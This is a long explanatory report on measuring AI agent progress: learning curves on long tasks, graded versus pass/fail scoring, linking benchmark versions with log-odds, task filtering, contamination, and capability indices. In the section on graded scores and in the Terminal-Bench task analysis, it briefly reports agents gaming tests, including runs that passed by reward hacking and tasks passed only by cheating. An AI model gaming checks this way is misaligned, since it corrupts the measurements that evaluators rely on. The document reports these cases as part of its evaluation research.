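OpenAI uses a shorter version, PostTrainBench Lite, with 12 combinations and five hours for each. An agent scores 0 if it matches the raw model and 1 if it matches or beats the official one. In *TrainExplorer*, GPT-5.6 Sol's version of Qwen3-4B reached 93.5% on function calling and the official version 84.0%. Both would score 1 under OpenAI's rule.

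### EdgeBench and its learning curve

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's AI research group Seed, has 134 tasks in science and machine learning, software, optimization, office work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts needed an estimated 57.2 hours per task on average, and up to 320. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours. They can submit work to a separate judge at any time and use its feedback to improve. The harness also scores the work at fixed intervals without telling the agent, which gives a curve of the best score over time.

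One task is to recreate the published analysis of the first gravitational wave detected. An agent running GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and only 27 of them raised its best score by 0.1 points or more. The score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 in uneven jumps.

Averaged over all 134 tasks, the curves are smooth. ByteDance's researchers found that they follow a log-sigmoid, an S-shaped curve when time is on a logarithmic scale:

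S(t) = M / (1 + (h / t)^β)

Here S(t) is the score after t hours, M is the ceiling the score approaches, h is the time when it reaches half of M, and β controls how steep the rise is. The curve fits the averages of all five models with an R² of at least 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve, so the first doubling of time added nearly seven points. With M = 56, h = 0.75 and β = 0.85, rough values chosen by hand, the formula gives 39.0, 45.1 and 51.2. It predicts that doubling the time from twelve hours to 24 would add only about two points, for a score of about 53.2.

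A very high R² is easier to reach here because the best score so far can never fall and averaging over many tasks smooths out the jumps. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well as the log-sigmoid, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points compared with its 0.390. A straight line on the logarithmic time scale did clearly worse, with a typical error of 0.717 points. The data therefore support an S-shaped curve but hardly favor the log-sigmoid over the other three.

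A better test of the curve is whether it predicts results it was not fitted to. When the researchers fitted it to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within one point on average, but most of the rise happens in those early hours. The formula also fitted longer runs, with 80 tasks run for 28 hours and 18 tasks for 72 hours, although the 72-hour runs included only two models.

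The researchers explain the curve with a model in which solving one part of a task helps an agent solve others. Progress is slow while the agent has solved little, and slow again when little remains. They say the formula can fail if tasks contain strong bottlenecks, and individual tasks often don't follow it.

Longer runs also give an agent more chances to get lucky. To separate luck from learning, the researchers compared one continuous 12-hour run by Opus 4.8 on each of 17 tasks with the best of six separate two-hour runs. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the best separate runs 36.1, so the agent did benefit from what it learned along the way.

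They also estimate that the speed of this learning doubles about every three months, based on the points an agent gains in two hours on 18 tasks where models start with similar scores. Eighteen tasks is a small sample for a claim about all agents.

A score on a test like this depends heavily on the time limit. *Avalon-M1* (2026) fitted the same type of curve to 784 runs on 49 EdgeBench tasks, comparing a single agent with teams of agents. The single agent led for about the first 24 minutes, then teams of two and four overtook it and finished only slightly ahead, scoring 0.192 and 0.198 compared with 0.185.

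### Two faults in pass/fail scoring

MLE-bench measures how good an agent's predictions are, then reduces the result to medal or no medal. PostTrainBench Lite gives no extra credit for results better than the official model's. Dong and colleagues attribute much of the saturation to scoring choices like these. They re-scored released runs of eight benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0, OSWorld-Verified, ALE-Bench, MLE-bench, METR's time-horizon suite, and two suites in which agents make programs faster, SWE-fficiency and AlgoTune.

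One fault is that pass/fail scores are too coarse. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of accepted patches that stricter tests reject varies by about 2 points between agents, while neighbors on the leaderboard are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. When Dong and colleagues corrected the scores with the stricter tests, 8 of the 18 neighboring pairs that weren't exactly tied swapped places. Deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes also reversed about eight pairs, so the original order was mostly noise. The correction did help identify the leaders, shrinking the group tied for first place from 23 agents to five. Better tests, more tasks and more attempts would all reduce this fault.

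The other fault is that the score is capped at a human reference. This cap makes ALE-Bench's ten best models tie instead of forming three groups when the pass mark is the median human, with five models passing 39 of the 40 problems. Dong and colleagues then gave partial credit below the median human and no extra credit above it, and the ten models still tied. The three groups returned when they gave credit only for the margin above the median human, which shows that the lost information was all above the reference.

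A higher pass mark doesn't solve the problem for long. Dong and colleagues chose the pass mark that best separated the 46 models released by the end of 2025, but the ten best of the 95 later models all tied under it. Giving each contest its own pass mark didn't help either.

### The clipped log-ratio score

Dong and colleagues propose a score that keeps counting above the reference:

s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / B) / log(R / B)))

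J is the measured quantity (such as a program's speed), B is a baseline, and R is a strong human or expert reference. G is 1 if the work passes a strict validity check and 0 if it doesn't. The score is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the reference, and it can't go above 3.

Suppose a program handles 100 requests a second and an expert's version handles 200. A pass/fail test set at the expert's level and the new score would treat six agents as follows:

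| Agent's result | Pass/fail | Clipped log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90 requests a second | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 |
| 400 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 3 (4 before the limit) |
| 1,600, but with wrong answers | 0 | 0 |

The logarithm makes the score independent of units, and it gives the same credit for doubling the speed twice as for quadrupling it once. A linear score would give the fifth agent 15 points, and that one task could decide the average. On ALE-Bench, where contest scores on one problem span four orders of magnitude, the top 5% of tasks account for 79% of a linear score but 11% of the log-ratio score.

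The limit of 3 keeps tasks with weak references from counting too much. In one SWE-fficiency task, the expert made the program only 0.1% faster. Without a limit, that task alone would make up a third of the benchmark's score.

Dong and colleagues also tested percentile ranks, which MLE-Bench Revised uses. These depend on the solutions being compared, and adding or removing models reversed the order of up to a third of pairs. The clipped log-ratio score separated both the older and the newer ALE-Bench models, and its ranking agreed with the human contest rating about as well as the pass/fail ranking did.

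They would report cost separately. When they combined cost and quality in one number, the ranking of the later models mostly reflected cost.

### How much saturation lies in the scoring

The evidence that graded scores can restore a ranking comes mainly from ALE-Bench. The table shows how many statistically distinct groups the ten best models form on each benchmark, except for SWE-fficiency, where it covers all seven models.

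| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Groups, pass/fail | Groups, new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |

The AlgoTune result is weak, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. On SWE-fficiency, the new score made no difference, although more than a third of runs beat the expert. On MLE-bench, the new score did slightly worse than medals because Kaggle metrics sometimes produce extreme values. In METR's suite, only 3.7% of runs beat the reference, so the new score could add little.

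ALE-Bench also never used pass/fail scoring. Dong and colleagues imposed it as an experiment. The result shows that pass/fail scoring can saturate a good benchmark, but not that it caused SWE-bench Verified to saturate, where they found nothing measurable to grade.

Dong and colleagues tested this more directly on Terminal-Bench 2.0. They reran 13 tasks whose tests already measure something, such as running time, and had the tests print the measurement. Four models made three attempts at each task, for about $115 in total. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass/fail scoring. On a task to speed up a financial calculation, all three passed every time, but Opus 5 typically made the calculation 10.9 times faster and the other two made it 1.3 times faster. Over all 13 tasks, the printed measurements separated only one more pair of models than pass/fail scoring did, and that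 difference disappeared when only passing runs counted. Pass/fail scoring clearly hid large differences on single tasks, but it is much less certain that it hid a difference in overall ability.

The claim is right for optimization tasks that the best agents already pass, but wrong as a general explanation. Dong and colleagues' own results suggest that noise and faulty tests are the bigger problems on SWE-bench Verified.

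Graded scores leave several problems unsolved. If the validity check is wrong, the score is wrong too. A model that has memorized a solution gets a high graded score, just as it would pass a pass/fail test. Agents can also exploit the measurement, although a reported number can make this easier to notice. In the Terminal-Bench rerun, two runs that passed by reward hacking stood out because their numbers were unusual. Reports, designs and other work with no natural quantity to measure still need human or AI judges, as in PaperBench.

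Chance also affects graded scores. On PostTrainBench, which uses them, the three leading agents scored 23.2%, 21.6% and 21.4%, with standard deviations of 1.1 to 2.4 points between runs. One possible compromise is to publish both graded and pass/fail scores. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a suite of 46 long command-line tasks, reports the average reward alongside the share of tasks on which an agent earns at least 95% of the available reward.

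### The price of long tests

Running every task once is expensive on all of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Time limit for each | Cost of running every task once |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 75 | 24 hours | Up to 1,800 GPU-hours |
| PaperBench | 20 | 12 hours | About $9,300 with o1, including grading |
| PostTrainBench | 28 | 10 hours | $600–750 in model fees for Claude Opus 4.6, plus up to $840 for GPUs |
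| EdgeBench | 134 | 12 hours | About 1,600 hours of agent time |

Many teams therefore run only part of a benchmark. EurekAgent attempted seven of MLE-bench's 75 competitions, and OpenAI's PostTrainBench Lite has fewer than half the combinations and half the time. These shortcuts make scores harder to compare because results from very different tests appear under similar names. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes keeping all the tasks but stopping each run once its outcome is predictable. That should work best for agents that get stuck early, and would be riskier on tasks like the gravitational-wave analysis, where the largest jump came after four hours.

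Human baselines are even harder to pay for. PaperBench tested eight people on four of its 20 papers. One expert would need about 7,700 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work, to attempt every EdgeBench task once, and a single attempt per task wouldn't show how much experts differ.

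## Why a change of benchmark breaks a trend line

When Terminal-Bench moved from version 2.1 to 3.0, the best official score fell from 83.4% to 34.4%. The new tasks were harder, and putting both scores on one trend line requires an estimate of how much harder. That estimate has to come from something the two versions have in common.

### Shared tasks or shared models

Exam boards face the same problem whenever they write a new exam. Suppose last year's students averaged 70% on one exam and this year's average 60% on another. This year's students may be weaker, or their exam may be harder. Exam boards can tell which by putting some of the same questions, called *anchor items*, in both exams. If both groups average 65% on the anchor items, they are about equally good, and the new exam is about 10 points harder. If this year's students average 75% on them, they are the better group, and the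 new exam is more than 10 points harder. Adjusting scores for this difference in difficulty is called *test equating*.

The anchor items are themselves a short test, so luck affects the result. *Propensity Score Methods for Local Test Score Equating* (2024) treats the anchor score as a noisy measure of ability and warns that the adjustment may fall short when the noise is large compared with the real differences between students.

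An anchor item also has to be about as hard, relative to the other questions, for both groups. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies this requirement to benchmarks that exist in several languages. Its anchors are the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages. These anchors put the English and translated questions on one difficulty scale, and a statistical test then shows which of the other questions are harder or easier in translation than that scale predicts.

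*Linking* means putting scores from different benchmarks on one scale through the tasks or models they share. Students can rarely take every version of an exam, but a model can, so benchmarks can be linked through shared models instead of shared questions. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), every model answers every question. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) linked 38 benchmarks whose scores came from different sets of models. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, and they say the main practical constraint is that benchmarks need enough models in common.

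Terminal-Bench 2.1 kept 61 of version 2.0's 89 tasks unchanged, and those 61 can serve as anchors for comparing scores between the two versions. Version 3.0 kept none of the tasks in 2.1, so the only link between those versions is the handful of models with scores on both.

### Log-odds

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing the two versions. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so an agent at 95% can gain at most 5 points. A 5-point gain also halves the failures of an agent at 90% but removes only a tenth of the failures of an agent at 50%.

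The *odds* of success are the number of passes for each failure. An agent with a pass rate of 80% has odds of 4, because it passes four times for every failure. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the pass rate. A pass rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, 88% has 2 and 95% has 3. Rates below 50% have negative log-odds, so 27% has −1.

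This unit comes from *item response theory*, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes as a set of techniques for estimating the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form, the log-odds that someone solves a task equal their ability minus the task's difficulty. If every task in a new suite is harder by the same amount, every model's log-odds should fall by about the same number. This *offset* would be enough to convert one scale into the other. The rule is exact only when all the tasks within a suite are equally difficult, which they never are.

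### From version 2.1 to version 3.0

When version 3.0 came out, Terminal-Bench published scores for six models on both version 2.1 and version 3.0. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 78.9% of attempts on version 2.1, so its odds were 0.789 / 0.211 = 3.74 and its log-odds were ln(3.74) = 1.32. On version 3.0 it passed 21.1%, which happens to equal its failure rate on version 2.1, so its log-odds were −1.32, a drop of 2.64.

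| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Log-odds, 2.1 | Log-odds, 3.0 | Drop (from unrounded values) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 1.64 | −0.67 | 2.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 1.29 | −1.34 | 2.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 1.32 | −1.32 | 2.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 1.08 | −1.77 | 2.84 |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% | 1.34 | −1.53 | 2.87 |
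| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 1.14 | −1.79 | 2.93 |

No single offset converts the old scores to the new ones. Subtracting the average drop of 2.70 points would put Fable 5 at 25.7% on version 3.0 instead of 33.8%, and Luna at 17.3% instead of 14.3%. Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8 also change places, which rules out any conversion that keeps the models in their old order.

A better conversion stretches the scale as well as shifting it. Doubling the old log-odds and subtracting 4 gives a version 3.0 score within 1.5 points of the actual one for every model except Grok 4.5, where it is 3.4 points too high. This rule fits two numbers to only six models, and Fable 5 strongly influences the fit. But if it is right, the same improvement looks twice as large on version 3.0 as on version 2.1, even in log-odds. Shifting the new scores to meet the old curve without also rescaling them would then make the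 pace of progress appear to double when the benchmark changed.

Scores for a seventh model, GPT-5.6 Sol, don't settle which conversion is right. Sol scored 34.4% on version 3.0, which implies a version 2.1 score of 88.7% by the average offset or 84.3% by the doubling rule. OpenAI reported 88.8%, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), but Sol scored 85.8% on Vals AI's Terminal-Bench leaderboard, which uses the Terminus 2 harness.

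The number of attempts is also small. On Terminal-Bench's official leaderboards, each model makes five attempts at each task, or 445 attempts on version 2.1 and 370 on version 3.0. Grok 4.5 had two more successful attempts than Opus 4.8 on version 2.1 and 12 fewer on version 3.0, so the change in their order could easily be chance.

Opus 4.8's drop of 2.64 has a standard error of up to 0.17 from chance in the attempts. Chance in which tasks the builders wrote could raise that to about 0.39. The drops for Fable 5 and Luna differ by 0.61, with a standard error of up to 0.25 from the attempts alone. This difference is probably too large to be all chance, although comparing the two most extreme of six models exaggerates it.

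The test setup also affects the size of the drop. OpenAI reported 84.3% for Luna on version 2.1, while the Terminal-Bench team reported 75.7%. Using OpenAI's figure changes Luna's drop from 2.93 to 3.47, a difference almost as large as the spread among the six models in a single setup.

### Tasks that current models fail

Builders of a new suite usually look for tasks that current agents can't do, which can make the next agents seem to improve faster than they do. Suppose two equally good agents each solve half of 100 candidate tasks, and their successes are unrelated. If the builders keep only the 50 tasks that the first agent failed, it scores 0% and the second scores about 50%. If the second agent came out six months later, a chart would show a gain of about 50 points between two equal agents. Real agents tend to fail many of the same tasks, so the actual effect is smaller.

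Terminal-Bench's call for version 3.0 tasks, on its website, set a target of "at most 30% solve rate from the best models at release". The best score at launch was close to 30%, so that score mostly reflects the difficulty the builders were aiming for.

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines the development records of Terminal-Bench 3.0, covering 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs. The builders rejected 555 submissions, most often because the task was too easy. Agents passed those tasks 64% of the time on average.

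Choosing tasks with low pass rates also brings in broken ones. Agents passed ambiguous submissions 17% of the time and unreliable ones 18%, about as rarely as many sound but difficult tasks. No agent passed 125 of the 639 tasks without cheating, and Lue Chee Lip and colleagues could confirm a working solution and a sound setup for only 78 of those. A task can have a pass rate of 0% because it is broken or because it is hard. Agents failed `pipeline-tied-weights` in all 18 ordinary attempts because the test environment broke before they could start. They failed `iron-codex` in all 33 attempts, but its reference solution worked and the typical failed run produced about 275,000 tokens. If builders later repair a broken task, scores rise even though agents haven't improved.

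The best measurement of how selecting questions changes a ranking predates these agent benchmarks and comes from language tests. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used four public test sets, two that ask whether one sentence follows from another and two that ask common-sense questions. A program removed the questions that were easy for a chosen model. The study repeated this with each of 18 models as the filter, then tested all 18 on the remaining questions.

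Stronger filters made tests harder for every model. On one sentence-pair test, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it. But the models' ranking changed with the filter. When the filter and the tested model shared a base model, the tested model typically fell several places and never rose. Human labelers had also disagreed most on the questions that survived strong filters, so the hardest test partly measured whether models matched doubtful answers.

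Filtering can push a model's score below chance. Phang and colleagues also examined ANLI, a set of examples that people wrote to fool particular models. RoBERTa-Large, one of those models, scored well below chance on two of ANLI's three parts. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on four-choice legal questions, showing it only the options. Replacing the wrong options lowered its score from 38.6% to 16.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A test biased in this way can't be a neutral starting point for a trend.

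Questions that exploit the weaknesses of one generation of models also become easier for later generations. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) found that models outperformed people on questions in Bamboogle, an older set meant to be hard for models.

Phang and colleagues raised several objections to their own result. Filtering left the models' scores on the sentence-pair tests between about 35% and 45%, where a few answers can change their ranking, so some of the instability would appear on any very hard test. Filtering with several models at once might be fairer, but it would take more resources and wouldn't remove the doubtful questions. They tested models that sort text into categories or choose between answers, and agents may behave differently.

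A more recent comparison shows no extra penalty for the models used in the selection. Terminal-Bench-Science calibrated its tasks against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 scored 12.7 points lower on the science tasks than on Terminal-Bench 3.0, and Sol scored 12.0 points lower. Four other models with scores on both suites scored 10.6 to 12.4 points lower. In log-odds, Opus 5 and Sol fell the least, by 0.55 and 0.60, while Luna fell by 1.59. This is weak evidence, because the two suites cover different fields and Luna passed only 3.3% of its science attempts. But it suggests that reviewers who choose tasks by judgment distort rankings less than a program that deletes every question one model finds easy.

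Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting examples that current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. They are right that it isn't sufficient, as the broken Terminal-Bench submissions show. For agents, though, a suite that ignored difficulty would often be saturated at release. A builder could keep the advantages of both approaches by publishing scores on an unfiltered sample of the candidate tasks alongside those on the main suite. The difference between the two would show how much filtering had lowered the starting scores.

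### Contamination and links between benchmarks

Contamination also makes progress look faster, because it raises scores most at the end of a benchmark's life, when models have had the most time to train on its tasks. Linking the benchmark's scores to those of its successor can make this error permanent.

Suppose an agent would score 80% on an old benchmark without memorization, but memorization raises its score to 86.2%. The 6.2-point difference is the same as the contribution of GPT-5.2's 31 suspicious passes to its SWE-bench Verified score. It raises the agent's log-odds from 1.39 to 1.83. If an analyst uses this agent to link the old benchmark to a new one, the new benchmark will seem 0.45 log-odds harder than it is, and every later model's converted score will be too high by the same amount. Reusing old tasks as anchor items in the new benchmark has the same weakness, because newer models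 may have seen those tasks in training.

A new benchmark can also seem harder than it is because few models have done well on it yet. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve that relates ability to score. Converted scores on such a benchmark would be too high until results from stronger models improve the estimate.

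### Scores that bunch near the top

As scores bunch together near 100%, progress appears to slow, and it then appears to recover when a new benchmark arrives. Suppose a company's agent starts at 50% and gains 0.5 in log-odds every quarter. Its score rises by 12 percentage points in the first quarter, then by 11, 9, 6, 4 and 3. If the company then switches to a suite that is 2.7 harder in log-odds, the agent starts at 57% and gains 12 points in the next quarter. News reports could easily describe this as a plateau followed by a breakthrough.

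Gaps between models shrink as scores approach 100%, and converting scores to log-odds corrects for this only if every remaining failure reflects a lack of ability. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.9 points on Vals AI's leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, but by 27.5 points on version 4.0. In log-odds, the lead was 0.16 on the old version and 1.13 on the new one. The two versions were run with different harnesses, but that is unlikely to explain a sevenfold increase. Some of the last failures on version 2.1 probably came from time limits, bad luck or faulty tasks, which a better model can do little about.

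Ho and colleagues warn that several benchmarks saturating one after another can be mistaken for an acceleration in progress, because nobody knows in advance how much harder each benchmark is than the last, or how wide a range of ability it covers. If each new benchmark is only slightly harder than the one before, agents will saturate them in quick succession even at a constant rate of progress.

### Changes that can push either way

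A new suite often comes with new harnesses and time limits, which can affect scores. More generous limits usually raise them. In Anthropic's tests, changing the memory limits moved one model's score by 6 points. Tighter limits would make progress look slower than it was. When Terminal-Bench 4.0 raised its limits, most scores rose, but Claude Sonnet 5's fell. According to Terminal-Bench, Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and struggled with the remaining limit on output length.

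The harness can also reverse a ranking, as on SWE-bench Pro. On the official leaderboard for version 2.1, GPT-5.5 beat Fable 5 by 0.3 points when each ran in its own company's harness, but Fable 5 led by 2.2 points when both ran in Terminus 2. A trend made of company-reported scores therefore combines improvements in models and harnesses. Such a trend is reasonable for tracking what the best available product can do, but it doesn't show how much the models themselves improved.

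When companies withdraw old models, nobody can check any of these effects by running those models on the new suite. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) describes a case involving TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. For one part of TruthfulQA, its makers had discarded the questions that one version of GPT-3 answered correctly. Related GPT-3 models did significantly better on the rest. Writing new questions in the same way required the original GPT-3 version, which was no longer available, so *Benchmark Inflation* left out the filtered part.

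Withdrawal leaves the link between benchmarks dependent on a few recent models, and it can bias the trend in either direction depending on which models they are. If Fable 5 were the only link between Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 3.0, the offset would be 2.32, compared with 2.93 if the link were Luna. That difference of 0.61 is nearly as large as Fable 5's 0.65 lead over Opus 4.8 on version 3.0.

Even an old model that is still available may be too weak to be much use for linking. For a model that scored 40% on version 2.1, the average offset predicts a score of 4.3% on version 3.0, or about 16 passes in 370 attempts, while the doubling rule predicts 0.8%, or about three passes. A few lucky attempts could change the estimate greatly, and a model with no passes has no log-odds, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. Old models are most useful for linking soon after a new suite appears, while they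 can still solve some of its tasks and their developers still offer them. METR re-estimated older models when it revised its own suite, but many benchmark builders test only the models that are current at launch.

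## Joining many benchmarks into one index

Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 3.0 can be roughly linked through the few models scored on both. An index links dozens of benchmarks at once. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates how hard each benchmark is and places every model on one scale. Artificial Analysis averages a set of current benchmarks and replaces some of them when they stop being useful. In November 2026, METR used an index of Epoch's type to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

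### Item response theory

Epoch's method borrows from item response theory, the source of the log-odds conversions between Terminal-Bench versions. An *item* is a single question or task. The simplest version, in which the log-odds of a pass equal ability minus difficulty, is called the Rasch model. Written as a probability, with ability θ and difficulty b, it is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A test-taker with an ability of 1 passes an item of difficulty 1 half the time and an item of difficulty 3 12% of the time. Plotting the probability of passing an item against ability gives an S-shaped line called the *item characteristic curve*.

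Abilities and difficulties must both be estimated from records of which agents passed which tasks. This is possible because a task's difficulty cancels out when one agent's log-odds of passing it are subtracted from another's. Suppose agent A passes a task 73% of the time and agent B passes it 50% of the time. Their log-odds are 1 and 0, so A's ability is 1 higher. On a task that is harder by 2, they pass 27% and 12% of the time, with log-odds of −1 and −2, and the gap is still 1. Similarly, the gap between one agent's log-odds on two tasks gives the difference in the tasks' difficulty.

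*Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, lists this "test-free measurement" among the reasons for the Rasch model's special status. According to the manual for the statistics program Stata, ability estimates from item response models in general have a similar property. They stay the same whichever items people take, but only if the model fits the data exactly.

Real tasks rarely fit the Rasch model, because some separate strong agents from weak ones sharply and others depend partly on luck. A common extension gives each task its own slope, which multiplies θ − b. An agent one unit above a task's difficulty passes 88% of the time if the slope is 2, but only 62% if the slope is 0.5. A program guesses all the abilities, difficulties and slopes, then adjusts them until the predicted results match the actual ones as closely as possible.

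### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's index treats a whole benchmark much like a single item. The formula that Ho and colleagues use is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), the same S-shaped curve as before. C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%. The slope α_b depends on how much the benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, scores rise sharply once models reach that level, so the slope is steep. The post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the resulting trade-off for someone writing 1,000 questions. Questions of equal difficulty measure capability precisely but only within a narrow range, while varied questions cover a wide range with more noise.

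The method uses average scores instead of passes and failures on individual tasks, so strictly speaking it isn't item response theory. Many benchmarks publish only averages, so using them let Ho and colleagues cover far more benchmarks. It also makes the result depend on how tasks are grouped into benchmarks. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, its tasks would count twice as much.

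For example, the fit might use scores from models A and B on an old benchmark and from models B and C on a new one.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – |
| B | 80% | 20% |
| C | – | 50% |

If the old benchmark has difficulty 0 and slope 1, A's capability is 0 and B's is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. B's log-odds on the new benchmark are −1.39. If the new benchmark's slope is also 1, its difficulty is 1.39 + 1.39 = 2.77 (from unrounded values). C scores 50% on it, so C's capability is also 2.77. Progress looks steady, with a gain of 1.39 from A to B and the same gain from B to C.

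But if the new benchmark's slope is 2, its difficulty and C's capability are both 2.08, and the gain from B to C is 0.69, half as large. Both versions reproduce all four scores exactly, since there are five unknowns and only four scores, so one shared model isn't enough to show which is right. If C also took the old benchmark, it would score 94% if the new benchmark's slope is 1 and 89% if it is 2. Deciding whether progress halved would then depend on a five-point difference near the top of an old test, which a few faulty tasks could easily hide.

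Epoch's table is much better connected. It has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with 253 unknowns to estimate.

The scale needs two arbitrary choices, because the predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty is increased by the same number, or if they are all doubled and the slopes are halved. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at high effort has 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 at medium effort to 150. Epoch plans to keep those values roughly the same as it adds benchmarks. Its last count was 41 benchmarks.

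**Missing scores.** The table would have 6,802 scores if every model had taken every benchmark, but about four-fifths of it is empty. The fitting program ignores the empty cells and looks for the values that minimize the squared errors on the existing scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

This works well if the gaps are unrelated to how a model would have scored, but companies choose which results to publish. Ho and colleagues checked whether this matters by comparing nine recent benchmarks that AI companies report in their announcements with ten that they don't. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to two or three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size, so this one could be due to chance. The index uses a model's highest score on each benchmark, according to *Frontier Lag*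 (2026), a study of how academic papers test AI. This probably favors models tested in many settings.

**Predicting held-out scores.** Ho and colleagues divided the scores into ten parts, fitted the formula to nine of them, predicted the tenth, and repeated this for each part. The predictions had an R² of 0.86 and a typical error of about 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough to predict which benchmarks a model will do well on, but not to separate two leading models three points apart. Some of the R² comes from differences in difficulty between benchmarks. Within single benchmarks, the average R² was 0.71 for those with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% made almost no difference.

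### Epoch's estimates of progress

In their December 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability had been rising by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A gain of 0.55 units is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or very roughly 15 points on the public scale. The estimate depends little on any single benchmark. When they dropped random benchmarks and repeated the fit 100 times, 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The choice of period had a larger effect, and including the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42.

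Progress also seems to have sped up. In the best fit with one bend, the rate rises in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, making it 1.95 times as fast. Most of the models that later advanced the frontier were reasoning models.

To test how reliable such a bend is, Ho and colleagues ran their method on simulated data. Under moderate noise, it detected a real doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. They recommend using the method only as a prompt to look for other evidence. METR's time horizons provide some for 2024. They are measured on separate tasks, and their growth sped up by about 1.75 times that year.

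### Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method: it runs every model on the same tests under the same conditions and takes a weighted average of the scores. It launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which has nine components, on October 27, 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

| Component | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office work within long business projects | 15% |
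| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across several business apps | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes that a maintainer would merge | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research on the command line | 15% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge, and not making up answers | 15% |
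| HLE-Diamond | Difficult expert questions | 10% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 61% on the physics problems, which contributed 0.15 × 59 + 0.10 × 61, or about 15 points, to its total of 58. AA-Briefcase needs a conversion first, because judges compare pairs of submissions and the result is an Elo rating, as in chess. The Artificial Analysis methodology page gives the formula as (Elo − 500) / 2000, so Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1812 counts as 65.6%.

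Scores on an index are hard to compare over time when its components change. Version 4.0 had ten components in January 2026, and by October Artificial Analysis had replaced, revised or removed all ten. The best score on the index changed as follows.

| Date | Version | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 3.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 73 |
| January 2026 | 4.0 | GPT-5.2 | 51 |
| July 2026 | 4.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 |
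| August 2026 | 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 |
| October 2026 | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |

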